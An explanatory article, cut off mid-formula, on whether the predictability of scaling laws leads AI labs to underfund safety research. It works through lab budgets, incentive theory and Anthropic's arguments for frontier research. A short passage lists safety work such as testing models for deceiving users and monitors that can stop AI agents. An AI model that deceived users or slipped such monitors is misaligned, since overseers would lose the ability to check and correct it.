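# Predictable returns to scaling and the funding of safety research inside AI labs

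## Scaling laws, research budgets and what crowding out means

AI labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train large models on large numbers of chips that they buy or rent. They have to divide this compute (the processing capacity used to train, test and run models) among many kinds of work. For large training runs they have an unusually good forecasting tool, formulas called scaling laws, which engineers use to estimate beforehand how well the finished model will predict text. Safety research, which aims to make models behave as intended or to find out when they do not, has no accepted equivalent, although some researchers have tried to fit scaling laws to alignment as well. A manager choosing between a larger training run and a project on, say, detecting deception inside a model therefore has a fairly firm estimate of what the first will produce but can only guess at the second.

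Some observers worry that labs will favor scaling over safety research in their budgets because the returns to scaling are easier to predict. Others reply that scaling earns the money that pays for safety research, or that competition between labs would leave safety underfunded even if nobody could predict the returns to scaling.

### How a scaling law works

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model practises predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a huge body of text. Engineers measure its error with the loss, or log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model sees the first three words, and its loss on "chocolate" is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to that word. The overall loss is the average over every token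 in the test text. A model that gave each correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

The simplest scaling law relates this loss to compute:

L(C) = E + (C₀/C)^a

Here L is the loss and C is the compute used for training. E is the irreducible loss, which no amount of compute removes, because text is partly unpredictable. The other term is the reducible loss. C₀ is the amount of compute at which the reducible loss equals 1, and the exponent a determines how quickly the reducible loss falls as compute grows. Researchers estimate E, C₀ and a by training a series of small models and fitting the curve to their results.

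Returns can be predictable and still diminish steeply. If a = 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a cut of about 11%. The next tenfold increase removes about 11% of what remains, so a hundredfold increase removes about 21%. Halving the reducible loss would take 2^20 times the compute, or roughly a million times.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), then mostly at OpenAI, made the relationship widely known in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They found that loss fell as a power of compute, data and model size, with an exponent of about 0.05 for compute. Their curve had no floor, so E was zero and the 11% applied to the whole loss. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), at DeepMind, corrected the earlier practice of favouring model size over training data. After training more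 than 400 models, they concluded that developers should increase the two in equal proportion. Their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, outperformed one four times larger that had used about the same compute. Their curve included a floor, and its constants imply that ten times the compute, spent in the best proportion, cuts the reducible loss by about 30%. That percentage depends a good deal on how one fits the curve.

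An accurate forecast turned the regularity into a planning tool. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. At the same price per unit of compute, a test run with a ten-thousandth of the compute costs $10,000 if the full run costs $100 million. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that the scaling relationship has held across six orders of magnitude of model size, and that many developers and investors use it to guide major investment decisions.

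### What the laws do not predict

Researchers can forecast a model's loss without knowing what the model will be able to do. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's success rate on a set of coding problems, but its report also described a reasoning task on which larger models had done steadily worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend. Bengio and colleagues later wrote that researchers cannot reliably predict when AI systems will acquire certain capabilities, and that scaling laws are empirical regularities that may break down at levels of compute not yet tried.

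Predicting revenue requires a further step. An older study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated that raising a training budget from $10 million to $100 million would lift the share of AI-written programs that passed their tests from about 65% to 75%, while a billion dollars would raise it to only about 80%. The curve doesn't predict whether customers would pay for the extra five points.

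GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, is the standard example of a model that failed as a product even though its loss was forecast correctly. Bengio and colleagues note that its technical gains were consistent with scaling laws. OpenAI still discontinued it. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that many people found the model disappointing. Josh You, an analyst at the research group Epoch AI, told the publication he believed OpenAI considered it worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

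Part of the explanation is that pretraining is only the first stage. In reinforcement learning, which follows it, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had nearly equal losses after pretraining. Yet o3 reached a capability score of 149, against 127 for GPT-4o, and reinforcement learning accounted for much of the difference. Jared Kaplan, first author on the 2020 paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but does not depend on the reinforcement-learning stage.

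Kaplan was responding to OpenAI's chief scientist, who on November 22, 2026 published the company's pretraining losses since GPT-3.5 as a step towards shared safety standards. Pachocki (2026) acknowledged in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the data would give competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a test-set loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Such a threshold is easy to locate afterwards, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

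The pace was also a surprise. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis of disclosed losses for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. Their fit left out one internal model. Steady growth in compute cannot produce this acceleration, because under the formula above, the yearly fall in loss shrinks when compute grows by the same factor every year. To make the fall seven times larger through scale alone, a lab that had been tripling its training compute each year would have to multiply it by more than 2,000 each year. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that OpenAI's total compute spending grows about threefold a year.

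That calculation assumes OpenAI had been scaling steadily before the bend, and it may not have been. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, argues that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of accumulated research and spare compute within a few months. If so, ordinary scale accounts for some of the steep stretch, and the flat stretch before it was the unusual part. OpenAI's chart cannot settle the matter because it plots loss against dates; Raschka would like to see it plotted against training compute. The measurement is also in doubt because the test set is small and because OpenAI changed, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, how it splits text into tokens, which may distort the comparison. Mowshowitz, however, doubts that the bend is an artefact.

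On either account, part of the progress came from research. A scaling law describes one training recipe. Better data or a better model design changes the constants, in the simplest case by lowering C₀, so that reaching the same loss takes less compute. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on every combination of yearly recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025. They found that improvements in data had the same effect as using 12 times as much compute, and improvements in the models the same effect as using 3.7 times as much. They measured this on fairly easy benchmarks and at small scale, so the figures may not carry over to the largest runs. But no scaling law in 2019 predicted which datasets would bring the gain. The predictable part of capability research (work meant to make models more able) is the return on running a known recipe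 at a larger size. Finding the next recipe is exploratory research whose chances of success are uncertain at the start, much like those of safety research.

### Where a lab's money goes

Final training runs, the predictable part of a lab's research, take up less of its budget than the attention paid to them would suggest. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion in 2024 on compute for developing models, as opposed to serving customers, and that 9.6% of this went to the final training runs of models it released. The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that were never released. For two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, they put the shares at 22.6% and 12.3%.

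These estimates have wide error bars. Denain and Wu took the Chinese companies' research compute from stock-market filings, but they estimated the cost of the final runs from the models' estimated training compute, hourly chip rental prices and the fraction of a chip's capacity that training uses. Leaving out one family of video models would lower MiniMax's share to about 12%. Still, in all three cases most of the research compute went to work other than the final runs.

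Most research compute does not necessarily go to work as uncertain as safety research, because many of those experiments are run to fit scaling laws or to test a change before a large run. An engineer who tries a new data mixture on a small model can read off the loss when the run ends. The idea may well fail, but the lab finds out quickly, and everyone accepts loss as the measure. Where capability experiments have an advantage over safety projects, it probably comes more from this quick, agreed check than from better odds of success.

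Research compute is itself only one part of a lab's costs. Epoch AI has divided the 2025 costs of three companies as follows.

| | Anthropic, full year | MiniMax, January to September | Z.ai, January to June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
| Research compute | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Compute for serving customers | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, including other costs | 15% | 23% |
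| Other costs | included under staff | 27% | 15% |

The Anthropic column is the weakest, since it rests on press reports of the company's own projections near the end of the year, and Epoch AI calls its estimates for Anthropic somewhat speculative. None of the three columns lists safety research separately. Spending on it is spread over research compute and salaries, and an outsider cannot separate it from spending on capability research in either.

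### Kinds of safety research

Such a row would cover several kinds of work. Alignment researchers study how to give AI systems the aims their developers intend, for example by training a model on human judgements of its answers, or by finding ways for people to supervise work they cannot fully check. Interpretability researchers study what goes on inside a trained model and how that produces its behaviour. Evaluation teams test models for dangerous abilities and for misconduct such as deceiving users. Other groups build safeguards, including filters against misuse and monitors that watch AI agents at work and can stop them.

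These kinds of safety research differ in how soon anyone can tell whether they have succeeded. A team building a misuse filter can report next month what fraction of attacks it blocked, while a team trying to read a model's goals from its internal workings may need years, and even then may not know whether its method would catch a model that was hiding something. A preference for measurable returns, meaning results that managers can forecast and check soon afterwards, would therefore favor some kinds of safety research over others.

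### Three meanings of crowding out

Economists say that one use of resources crowds out another when it causes the other to receive less. The textbook case is government borrowing that raises interest rates and so discourages private investment. Applied to AI labs, the phrase can refer to three claims, and people who disagree about it are sometimes discussing different ones.

The strongest crowding-out claim is that a lab does less safety research in absolute terms, whether measured in money, compute or staff, than it would have done if the returns to scaling had been harder to forecast. This claim is also the hardest to reconcile with fast-growing budgets. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the three months to September 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. But the claim could still be true, because safety spending can rise every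 year and remain below the level it would otherwise have reached. A small safety budget would not prove the claim, because investors might have supplied far less money if returns had been harder to forecast, and the safety team might then have been smaller still.

A weaker claim is that safety research receives a smaller share of the budget, even if its funding grows. Suppose a lab's compute budget grew as Anthropic's did, from $433 million to an annual rate of close to $40 billion, while safety research fell from 10% of it to 1%. Safety compute would still have risen about ninefold, from about $43 million to about $400 million. The percentages are invented, but the same result holds for any lab growing that fast. Whether this counts as crowding out depends on what share the lab would have chosen, with the same budget, if its managers had been equally unsure of the returns to safety research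 and to scaling. The share can also fall without any crowding out, because training runs use more chips each year, while an interpretability team that studies one finished model may not need many more than before.

The remaining claim concerns what safety researchers work on rather than how much the lab spends on safety in total. A lab could hold its safety budget at a constant share and still move people from open-ended interpretability to tests that yield a score every quarter. The baseline is the mix of projects the lab would have funded if it had judged them by their expected value, including value that arrives late or is hard to measure. Spending totals would not show this shift even if labs published them in full, and guaranteeing safety research a fixed share of compute would not prevent it. Detecting it would require knowing which projects the lab turned down.

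Nobody can observe the budget a lab would have set if there were no scaling laws, so evidence for any of these claims has to be indirect. A researcher can compare a lab with itself in earlier years, but its revenue, its rivals and the abilities of its models changed over the same period. Other industries offer a cleaner comparison, because firms there have chosen between projects that differed mainly in how soon and how visibly they would produce returns. Applying that evidence to AI labs requires assuming that they choose in a similar way.

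## The case that predictable returns draw resources away from safety research

Predictable returns can hurt safety research only if several claims hold, and different writers support different ones. The first comes from Anthropic researchers. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez et al., 2022) says that scaling laws "de-risk investments" in large models. A developer can calculate the cost of a training run precisely, and can also calculate the return where some valuable output improves smoothly as the loss falls. The paper contrasts this with speculative research projects, which can absorb an open-ended amount of money for an uncertain result. It adds that predictability makes the logic of an investment more obvious and may help to justify it within large institutions. Dario Amodei, who helped write the paper, has to make such decisions as Anthropic's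 chief executive.

"Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" also tries to extend forecasts from loss to something a customer might want. In its experiment, language models of increasing size predicted how people would rate films, without special training for the task, and the error fell smoothly as the models grew. A company that sells recommendations could in principle use such a curve to decide how large a model to pay for.

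An appendix to the paper lists ways developers use scaling laws, including to choose between scaling and other research. A developer can test whether an improvement other than scale, such as a new model design, still helps as models get larger. If it does not, the developer can move staff time to scaling. This is the closest Ganguli and colleagues come to describing crowding out, but the work that loses staff in their example is other capability research rather than safety research.

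The paper recommended more safety work, including shared computing facilities for academics, more "red teaming" (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), better evaluation tools, and research into why some capabilities appear suddenly. Its reasons were that large models are hard to characterise, that no standards existed for releasing them safely, and that academics were well placed to study safety but could not afford the compute. It did not argue that labs neglect safety research because scaling is easier to forecast. That claim is an inference from the economics of how firms choose projects and reward staff.

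### Why predictability alone should not matter

A risk-neutral firm cares only about the average result of its decisions, so predictability alone gives it no reason to fund scaling over safety research.

Suppose scaling always returns 1.10 for every unit a lab spends on it. A safety project that costs one unit has a 10% chance of returning 15 and otherwise returns nothing. Its expected return is 0.10 × 15 = 1.5, so a risk-neutral lab should fund it ahead of scaling. In this invented example, the lab collects the whole 15. If most of the benefit goes to other people, the lab has a reason, unrelated to predictability, to underfund the project.

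A risk-averse lab can still reduce its risk by funding many projects. With 100 independent projects like this one, the chance of earning less than scaling would have is about 21%. With 1,000, it is below 1%. No lab runs 1,000 separate safety projects, and the projects a lab does run may fail together, for instance if they all depend on a method that stops working on larger models. But uncertainty can also make a project more valuable, because a lab that can abandon a failing project early loses only what it has spent so far, while it keeps the full gain from a success.

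Anyone who thinks predictability matters must therefore explain why an uncertain project would lose funding to a predictable one even when the uncertain project has the higher average return. Economists and organisation theorists have proposed several mechanisms that could cause this.

### Investors and internal reviews

An investor knows less about a lab's research than the researchers do. Suppose two kinds of safety proposal look the same to the investor. Half have a 10% chance of returning 15 times the investment, and the other half have a 2% chance. Their expected returns are 1.5 and 0.3 times the investment, which average 0.9. An investor who can't tell them apart will fund scaling, which returns 1.10, and turn down both kinds, including the one worth more than scaling. Economists call this adverse selection. It happens here because the investor can't check the odds, not because the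 investor is unwilling to take risks.

Bengio and colleagues observe that many investors use the scaling relationship to guide major decisions, which fits this account. But investors in an AI company usually buy a share of the whole company, and managers then divide the money. For the investors' preference to affect safety research, it has to influence those managers, perhaps through the plans a company presents when it raises money or the milestones it must meet before it can raise more. This is plausible but still a conjecture. Scaling also gives investors a weaker check than it appears to, as the case of GPT-4.5 showed.

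Managers inside the lab review projects repeatedly and stop some of them. Suppose the safety project must pass three reviews and, because it lacks convincing early results, has a 60% chance of passing each one, whether or not it would eventually have succeeded. Its chance of passing all three is 0.6³, or about 22%, so its expected return falls from 1.5 to about 0.32, less than a third of the 1.10 expected from scaling. If the training run also faced three reviews but had a 98% chance of passing each one because its loss followed the predicted curve, its expected return would fall only to about 1.04.

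The figure of 0.32 is based on spending the whole unit even when a review stops the project. A lab would more likely release the money in stages and keep whatever was unspent if the project stopped. The table compares some possibilities for the same project.

| Reviews of the safety project | Expected return | Expected spending | Return per unit spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Three, each passed 60% of the time, all money committed at the start | 0.32 | 1 | 0.32 |
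| Three, each passed 60% of the time, one quarter of the money released before each review and the last quarter after the third | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| One, after a quarter of the money, which stops every project that would fail and no others | 1.5 | 0.33 | 4.6 |

Releasing the money in stages helps the project, but not enough to match scaling, which would require it to pass each review about 83% of the time. In the last row, however, a review makes the project far more attractive than it was without one. Reviews harm uncertain research when early evidence is only weakly related to the eventual outcome. They help it most when failures show early, because the lab then pays for only a small part of each failed project.

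AI labs mostly keep private how they review safety projects. Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence* offers one glimpse of their habits. It is an investor's account of a 2026 interview with Ted Moskovitz, who leads Anthropic's Science of Scaling team. He explained that a researcher doing a PhD can follow a question because it is interesting, but at the company he has to weigh costs against benefits and ask whether the answer would be "ultimately less useful to making Claude smarter". The experiments that pass this test go to the people who decide on the big training runs. An interpretability project would probably do badly on this test, but Moskovitz was describing a team whose purpose is scaling, and Anthropic may well judge its interpretability researchers differently.

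### Pay and promotion

The most developed theory of why measurable work wins concerns pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled an employee who divides effort among several tasks while the employer sees only a noisy measure of the result of each. For two tasks the wage is

w = α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + β

Here x₁ and x₂ are the measured results, β is a fixed salary, and α₁ and α₂ determine how much the employee earns for each extra unit of measured result. The employer has to choose the two rates. If the noise in the two measures is unrelated, and effort on one task does not make the other more tiring, the best rate for task i is

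αᵢ = Bᵢ / (1 + r·Cᵢᵢ·σᵢ²)

Bᵢ is the value to the employer of a little more effort on the task, r is the employee's dislike of risk, Cᵢᵢ describes how quickly extra effort on the task becomes burdensome, and σᵢ² is the variance of the noise in the measurement. A noisy measure makes a bonus risky, and an employer has to compensate a cautious employee for the risk, so pay should depend less on noisier measures.

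Suppose two tasks are equally valuable, with B = 1 and r·C = 1 for both. The best rate is 0.91 for work on a training recipe with a variance of 0.1, and 0.10 for work on alignment with a variance of 9. The rate approaches zero as the variance grows further. An employee who responds to money will put far more effort into the training recipe, even though the employer values the two tasks equally.

This is the part of the theory that supports crowding out. The rest of it is less helpful, because an hour that a researcher spends on one project is usually an hour taken from another. Suppose the employer can measure task 1 perfectly and task 2 not at all. Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best rate on the measured task then becomes

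α₁ = B₁ − B₂·(C₁₂/C₂₂)

C₁₂ measures how much effort on the first task adds to the burden of further effort on the second. When the tasks do not compete, C₁₂ is zero and the best pay rate for the first task is its full value, B₁. With B₁ = B₂ = 1 and C₁₂ half the size of C₂₂, the best rate falls to 0.5. If the burden depends only on the total hours worked across both tasks, C₁₂/C₂₂ is 1 and the best rate falls to zero. An employer who cannot measure the second task can encourage it only by paying less for the first.

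Their example was the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drop curiosity and creative thinking for whatever the test covered. In the model, a fixed salary can be better than a bonus even if the tests measure basic skills perfectly. The result does not require aversion to risk. In another of their examples, a homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes on time but not whether the builder pays attention to detail. The homeowner does best to offer a fixed fee, even if the builder does not mind risk.

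A lab that followed Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory would pay its researchers less for benchmark gains if those gains came at the expense of safety work. Pay would therefore crowd out safety research only if labs rewarded measured results more strongly than the theory recommends. The model also assumes that people enjoy work up to a point and will do some without a bonus, and many safety researchers presumably care about the outcome as well. Holmstrom and Milgrom thought the model best suited to pay over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year, which is a short time for an interpretability project.

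A firm can also separate the tasks. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that an employer should put the tasks that are easiest to measure into one job and the rest into another, even when the two employees are equally able. An AI lab with a separate safety team has done roughly this, so its alignment researchers don't have to take time from safety work to improve benchmark scores. But in the model, the employer gives stronger incentives to the employee whose work is easier to measure and asks that employee for more effort.

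A lab also cannot separate scaling from safety at every level of management, because an executive has to divide the compute among the teams and is responsible for both. Separate teams spare researchers the conflict between the two goals, but the executive still faces it if the board or the market judges that executive mainly by the models the company releases.

Lower-level managers may also avoid uncertain projects because they may have only one or two, while the company can spread its money over many. A manager whose safety project has a 10% chance of success will have nothing to show for it nine times out of ten. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention earlier work by Holmstrom and Ricart i Costa, which found that a firm's rules for approving investments, including the minimum return it demands, affect whether risk-averse managers propose risky projects. A risk-neutral company can therefore end up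 with a cautious budget, because its executives may never see the riskier proposals.

### Learning from quick results

An organisation that repeats whatever worked last time may drift away from slow research, even without bonuses or nervous managers. In *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, the organisation theorist James March (1991) distinguished exploiting what a firm already does well from exploring new possibilities. He wrote that the returns from exploration are "systematically less certain, more remote in time" and further removed within the organisation from the people who act. A firm that learns from experience tends to refine its exploitation faster than its exploration. March argued that this is likely to work well in the short run but be self-destructive in the long run.

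Safety research can quickly lose funding to scaling even if no safety project has failed and nobody at the lab has decided that safety matters less. Suppose a lab starts with equal budgets for scaling and exploratory safety research. Each quarter, it raises a programme's budget by 5% if the programme has produced a visible gain and cuts it by 5% if not. Scaling shows a gain every quarter, but the safety projects need three years before anyone can judge them. By then, the safety budget will have fallen by 46% and the scaling budget will have grown by 80%, leaving safety with 23% of the total instead of half.

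Accurate forecasts do not always protect a firm against this. Managers who knew that the safety projects were worth 1.5 on average would not punish them for three quiet years, but they could still do worse by following their forecasts too closely. Fang and Levinthal (2008) found that in problems that take several steps, a firm that always picks the option with the best current forecast can earn less on average than one that relies on its forecasts less aggressively and searches more widely, even if the forecasts are unbiased. Searching teaches the firm something, and it can also lead to choices that hold up better over the later steps. For a lab, this would mean that following a scaling law at every budget round may not be the best policy even if the law is correct, though Fang and Levinthal were studying organisations in general and the match with AI development is loose.

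Safety research is also at a disadvantage because its successes are often events that do not happen. Suppose a new model would have a 5% chance of causing a serious incident within a year of its release, and a safety measure, if it works, cuts that chance to 1%. A manager thinks the measure is equally likely to work or to do nothing. If a year passes without an incident, Bayes' rule implies that the manager's confidence in the measure should rise from 50% to 51%, since a year without an incident was very likely either way. It would take more than 50 such releases without an incident to raise that confidence to 90%.

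The measure might still be extremely valuable. If a serious incident would cost the lab $10 billion, cutting its probability by four percentage points is worth $400 million per release. Yet the team responsible has almost no evidence of this saving to show at its next budget review, while a team that lowered the model's loss can show the improvement on a chart. Teams that work on frequent failures, for example by building misuse filters, get credit much sooner. The problem is worst for rare, severe failures, which are also the ones many people have in mind when they worry about advanced AI.

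### Most capability research is uncertain too

All of these mechanisms seem to overstate how much labs avoid uncertain research. If labs avoided it, they would spend nearly all of their research compute budget on large runs of known recipes. But Denain and Wu's estimates showed that most of the money goes to other work, much of it experiments that may yield nothing.

People who believe in crowding out can reply that these experiments, though uncertain, can be scored quickly using the loss or a benchmark. This puts them in the last row of the table above, where a project with a 10% chance of success returned 4.6 per unit spent because the lab could drop failures after spending a quarter of the money. An alignment project with the same odds and the same prize, but no trustworthy early result, belongs in the row that returned 0.60.

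Scaling laws add to this advantage because they not only predict the result of a large run but also give researchers a common unit for judging other improvements. Ganguli and colleagues give the example of a new approach that improves performance as much as making the model 10% larger. A manager who knows this can compare the cost of the research with the cost of the extra 10%. Ganguli and colleagues also note that researchers can judge a new algorithm by whether it shifts the scaling law favourably. A capability researcher can therefore test an uncertain idea and come back with a result that the manager can convert into dollars, whereas an interpretability researcher who has found out how a model represents its goals has no accepted way to convert that finding into a comparable figure.

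The quick scores can mislead. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes multi-query attention, a change that reduces the memory needed by the part of a language model that relates tokens to one another. When it appeared in 2019, researchers tested it mainly on small models, for which memory was not a major concern, so its benefits were not immediately apparent. It became crucial later, as models grew. A lab that had judged it strictly by an early, small test would have discarded a good idea. So the review of a capability experiment is not quite perfect, although the table assumes it is. Later tests at larger scale did give multi-query attention a second chance, but a safety idea without any agreed test may not get one.

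The reply saves the argument by changing it. In the revised version, safety research is at a disadvantage because it lacks a quick, agreed test, and the predictability of large training runs only partly explains why capability research has one. If scaling laws broke down, labs could still use benchmarks to choose among experiments, and slow safety research would be about as badly off as before. A safety project with a fast, trusted score, however, should have little trouble getting funds.

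This version of the argument can also be checked. If labs neglect safety research because it lacks quick tests, they should also neglect slow capability research, such as work on a new kind of computer chip or an entirely different model design that will not beat existing ones for years. A lab that funded such projects generously but underfunded slow safety research would have some other reason.

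### AI assistance and the price of experiments

AI tools may be widening the gap. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which a small team worked for 11 weeks and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, though the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

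Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks that METR gave AI too much of the credit. Researchers come up with ideas and write the code to test them, but they need compute to run the tests. He uses a model from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which

progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

where L is research labour, whether human or AI, and C is the compute available for research. If AI tools double L and C stays the same, progress goes up by a factor of 2^0.55, or 1.46. The value of one more unit of compute goes up by the same 46%, because each chip now has more good ideas waiting for it. A lab that can buy compute at a constant price should keep adding it until C has doubled too, and progress then doubles. This is why Tadepalli writes that Anthropic would have a "strong incentive" to increase its research compute in proportion to the help it gets from AI.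 Once he accounts for the extra compute, the share of the acceleration due to AI itself falls below half.

His model has no separate term for safety research, so working out the effect on safety means adding one. Suppose a lab has a fixed amount of research compute and gives 10% of it to safety, a split at which an extra unit of compute would be equally valuable in either use. If the same formula holds for safety research, and AI tools double the effective labour in both fields, the value of an extra unit rises equally in both, so AI assistance alone gives the lab no reason to change the split.

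AI tools would draw compute away from safety research if they help more with work whose results a computer can check. This would be unsurprising, since an AI agent can try many variations of a training method overnight and keep the one with the lowest loss, but it has no such number to aim at when trying to find out whether a model is hiding something. Lorica notes that much of METR's evidence concerned tasks with clear answers and may not carry over to messier work. If AI tools double effective labour in capability research but raise it by only 20% in safety research, the formula's best ratio of safety compute to capability compute falls to 1.2/2, or 0.6, of its previous value. A safety share of 10% would then fall to about 6%, so with total compute fixed, safety researchers would lose more than a third of theirs.

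Such a loss can be hard to notice when total research compute is growing. Anthropic's overall compute spending is quadrupling each year, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. If research compute grew at the same rate, safety researchers would still have two and a half times as much compute after a year, compared with four times as much without the loss.

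## The case that scaling pays for safety research

People who think scaling helps safety research start from growth on that scale. They can accept that labs give safety a small share of compute, even a shrinking one, because they expect a lab that stayed small to have little money for safety research and no models worth studying. Anthropic has argued along these lines for years, and Amodei still does, although he now also calls for slowing down.

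### Frontier models as research material

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says that a major reason the company exists is the need to do safety research on frontier systems, the most capable models of the day. It gives four reasons why this research needs such systems. The most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human level. Some safety methods work only on large models. One is debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides for a person to judge. Researchers also need to learn how their methods change as models grow, because their main concern is future models. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence of that would probably have to come from large models.

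Anthropic says that renting access to another company's model would not be enough, because interpretability, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning require a lab to develop the system itself. *The Checklist*, a plan written from inside the company, warns that safety work there depends "in large part on our access to frontier technology", and lists a shortage of compute and a botched pretraining run among the threats to that access. If this is right, a budget that counts every training run as capability research understates what the lab does for safety, because an interpretability team can study a model that cost a billion dollars while paying only for its own experiments.

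Customers cover the cost of the model. In *Claude's constitution*, a January 2026 document on the character it wants its models to have, Anthropic writes that commercial success "allows us to do research on frontier models".

Amodei restated this argument most recently in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He writes that slowing down in 2023 to work on aligning that year's models would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. By contrast, he calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong.

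But Amodei uses the point to argue for slower progress. If current models can teach researchers so much, a lab doesn't need a larger one to keep them busy, and he thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. So the argument from access supports having a frontier model more strongly than building the next one. The bacteria comparison also fits poorly with the 2023 document, which defended safety research on the frontier models of that time, though Anthropic could answer that it had to build the teams and methods before the important models existed.

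### A small share of a growing budget

A growing lab can give safety a much smaller share of its compute than a static lab does and soon provide more compute for it in total. Suppose a static lab has 100 units of research compute a year and gives 30 of them to safety. A second lab starts with the same 100 units but gives safety only 6%, the share that Anthropic estimated for one week in July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). If the second lab's research compute quadruples every year, its safety team gets 6 units in the first year, 24 in the second and 96 in the third. Even if the safety share falls by a third each year, the team gets 6, then 16, then about 43 units, which is still more than the static lab's 30 by the third year. At that rate of growth, the lab could cut the share by almost three quarters every year without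 reducing safety's compute.

Predictable returns help because they bring in money from investors who would not fund a safety project on its own. The growing budget is a good answer to the claim that scaling leaves safety research with less money in absolute terms, but not to the claim that safety's share of the budget shrinks. It also assumes that managers will keep that share from collapsing. In the *Fortune* article *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, Nolan (2026) cites three former employees and two other people familiar with the company who said that Anthropic has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it has grown to more than 5,000 employees. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company remains true to its vision. These accounts concern culture, and nobody has shown a matching change in the safety budget.

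### When more capability is worth less

A developer that cares about safety might also choose to spend more on it as its models improve. *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, a post from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, describes a developer that shares a worried observer's values and beliefs but has to hurry, for instance because a rival is a year behind and it would be disastrous if the rival caught up. This developer spends on safety until one more unit of spending would do as much good on capability. If capability has diminishing returns, further capability is worth less to a more powerful developer, which therefore gives up more of it for safety.

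The size of the effect depends on how quickly the returns diminish. Suppose a lab has 110 units of spending to divide between safety and capability. One more unit spent on safety is worth 10/s, where s is the amount the lab already spends on safety. Each unit spent on capability initially buys one unit of capability. The table shows what the lab would spend on safety under two assumptions about the value of one more unit of capability, where c is the capability it already has.

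| | Value of more capability is 100/c | Value of more capability is 10,000/c² |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 10 |
| Budget doubles | 20 | 34 |
| Budget stays the same, but each unit buys twice as much capability | 10 | 17 |

A larger budget gives safety more money in both columns, but a larger share only in the second. The last row is closer to what happens when researchers find a better training recipe. In that row, when returns diminish slowly, the safety team gets no extra money, although the lab gives up more capability than before to fund it, because the same 10 units would now buy twice as much.

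It is also unclear whether capability is becoming less valuable to labs. Returns to compute diminish steeply when measured by loss, but labs care about what their models can do, and Amodei thinks the recent acceleration comes mainly from AI helping to build its successors. If each gain makes the next one come sooner, the value of a further gain may rise for a while, and the argument would then support the opposite conclusion. Redwood Research also cautions that advances spread between companies through products, new hires, conversations at parties and hacking, so a lab's capability grows by more than its lead, and it is the lead that would let the lab be more cautious.

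### Human feedback, from alignment research to chatbots

Some safety research pays for itself by making better products, and the best example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reinforcement learning needs a reward, which engineers used to write as a formula, such as the score in a video game. For many goals, nobody can write the formula, and a system that pursues a bad formula may do something its designers didn't want. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind tried to learn the reward from people instead.

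They showed people pairs of short video clips of a system's behaviour and asked which was better. They then trained a second model, the reward model, to give each clip a score r so that

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

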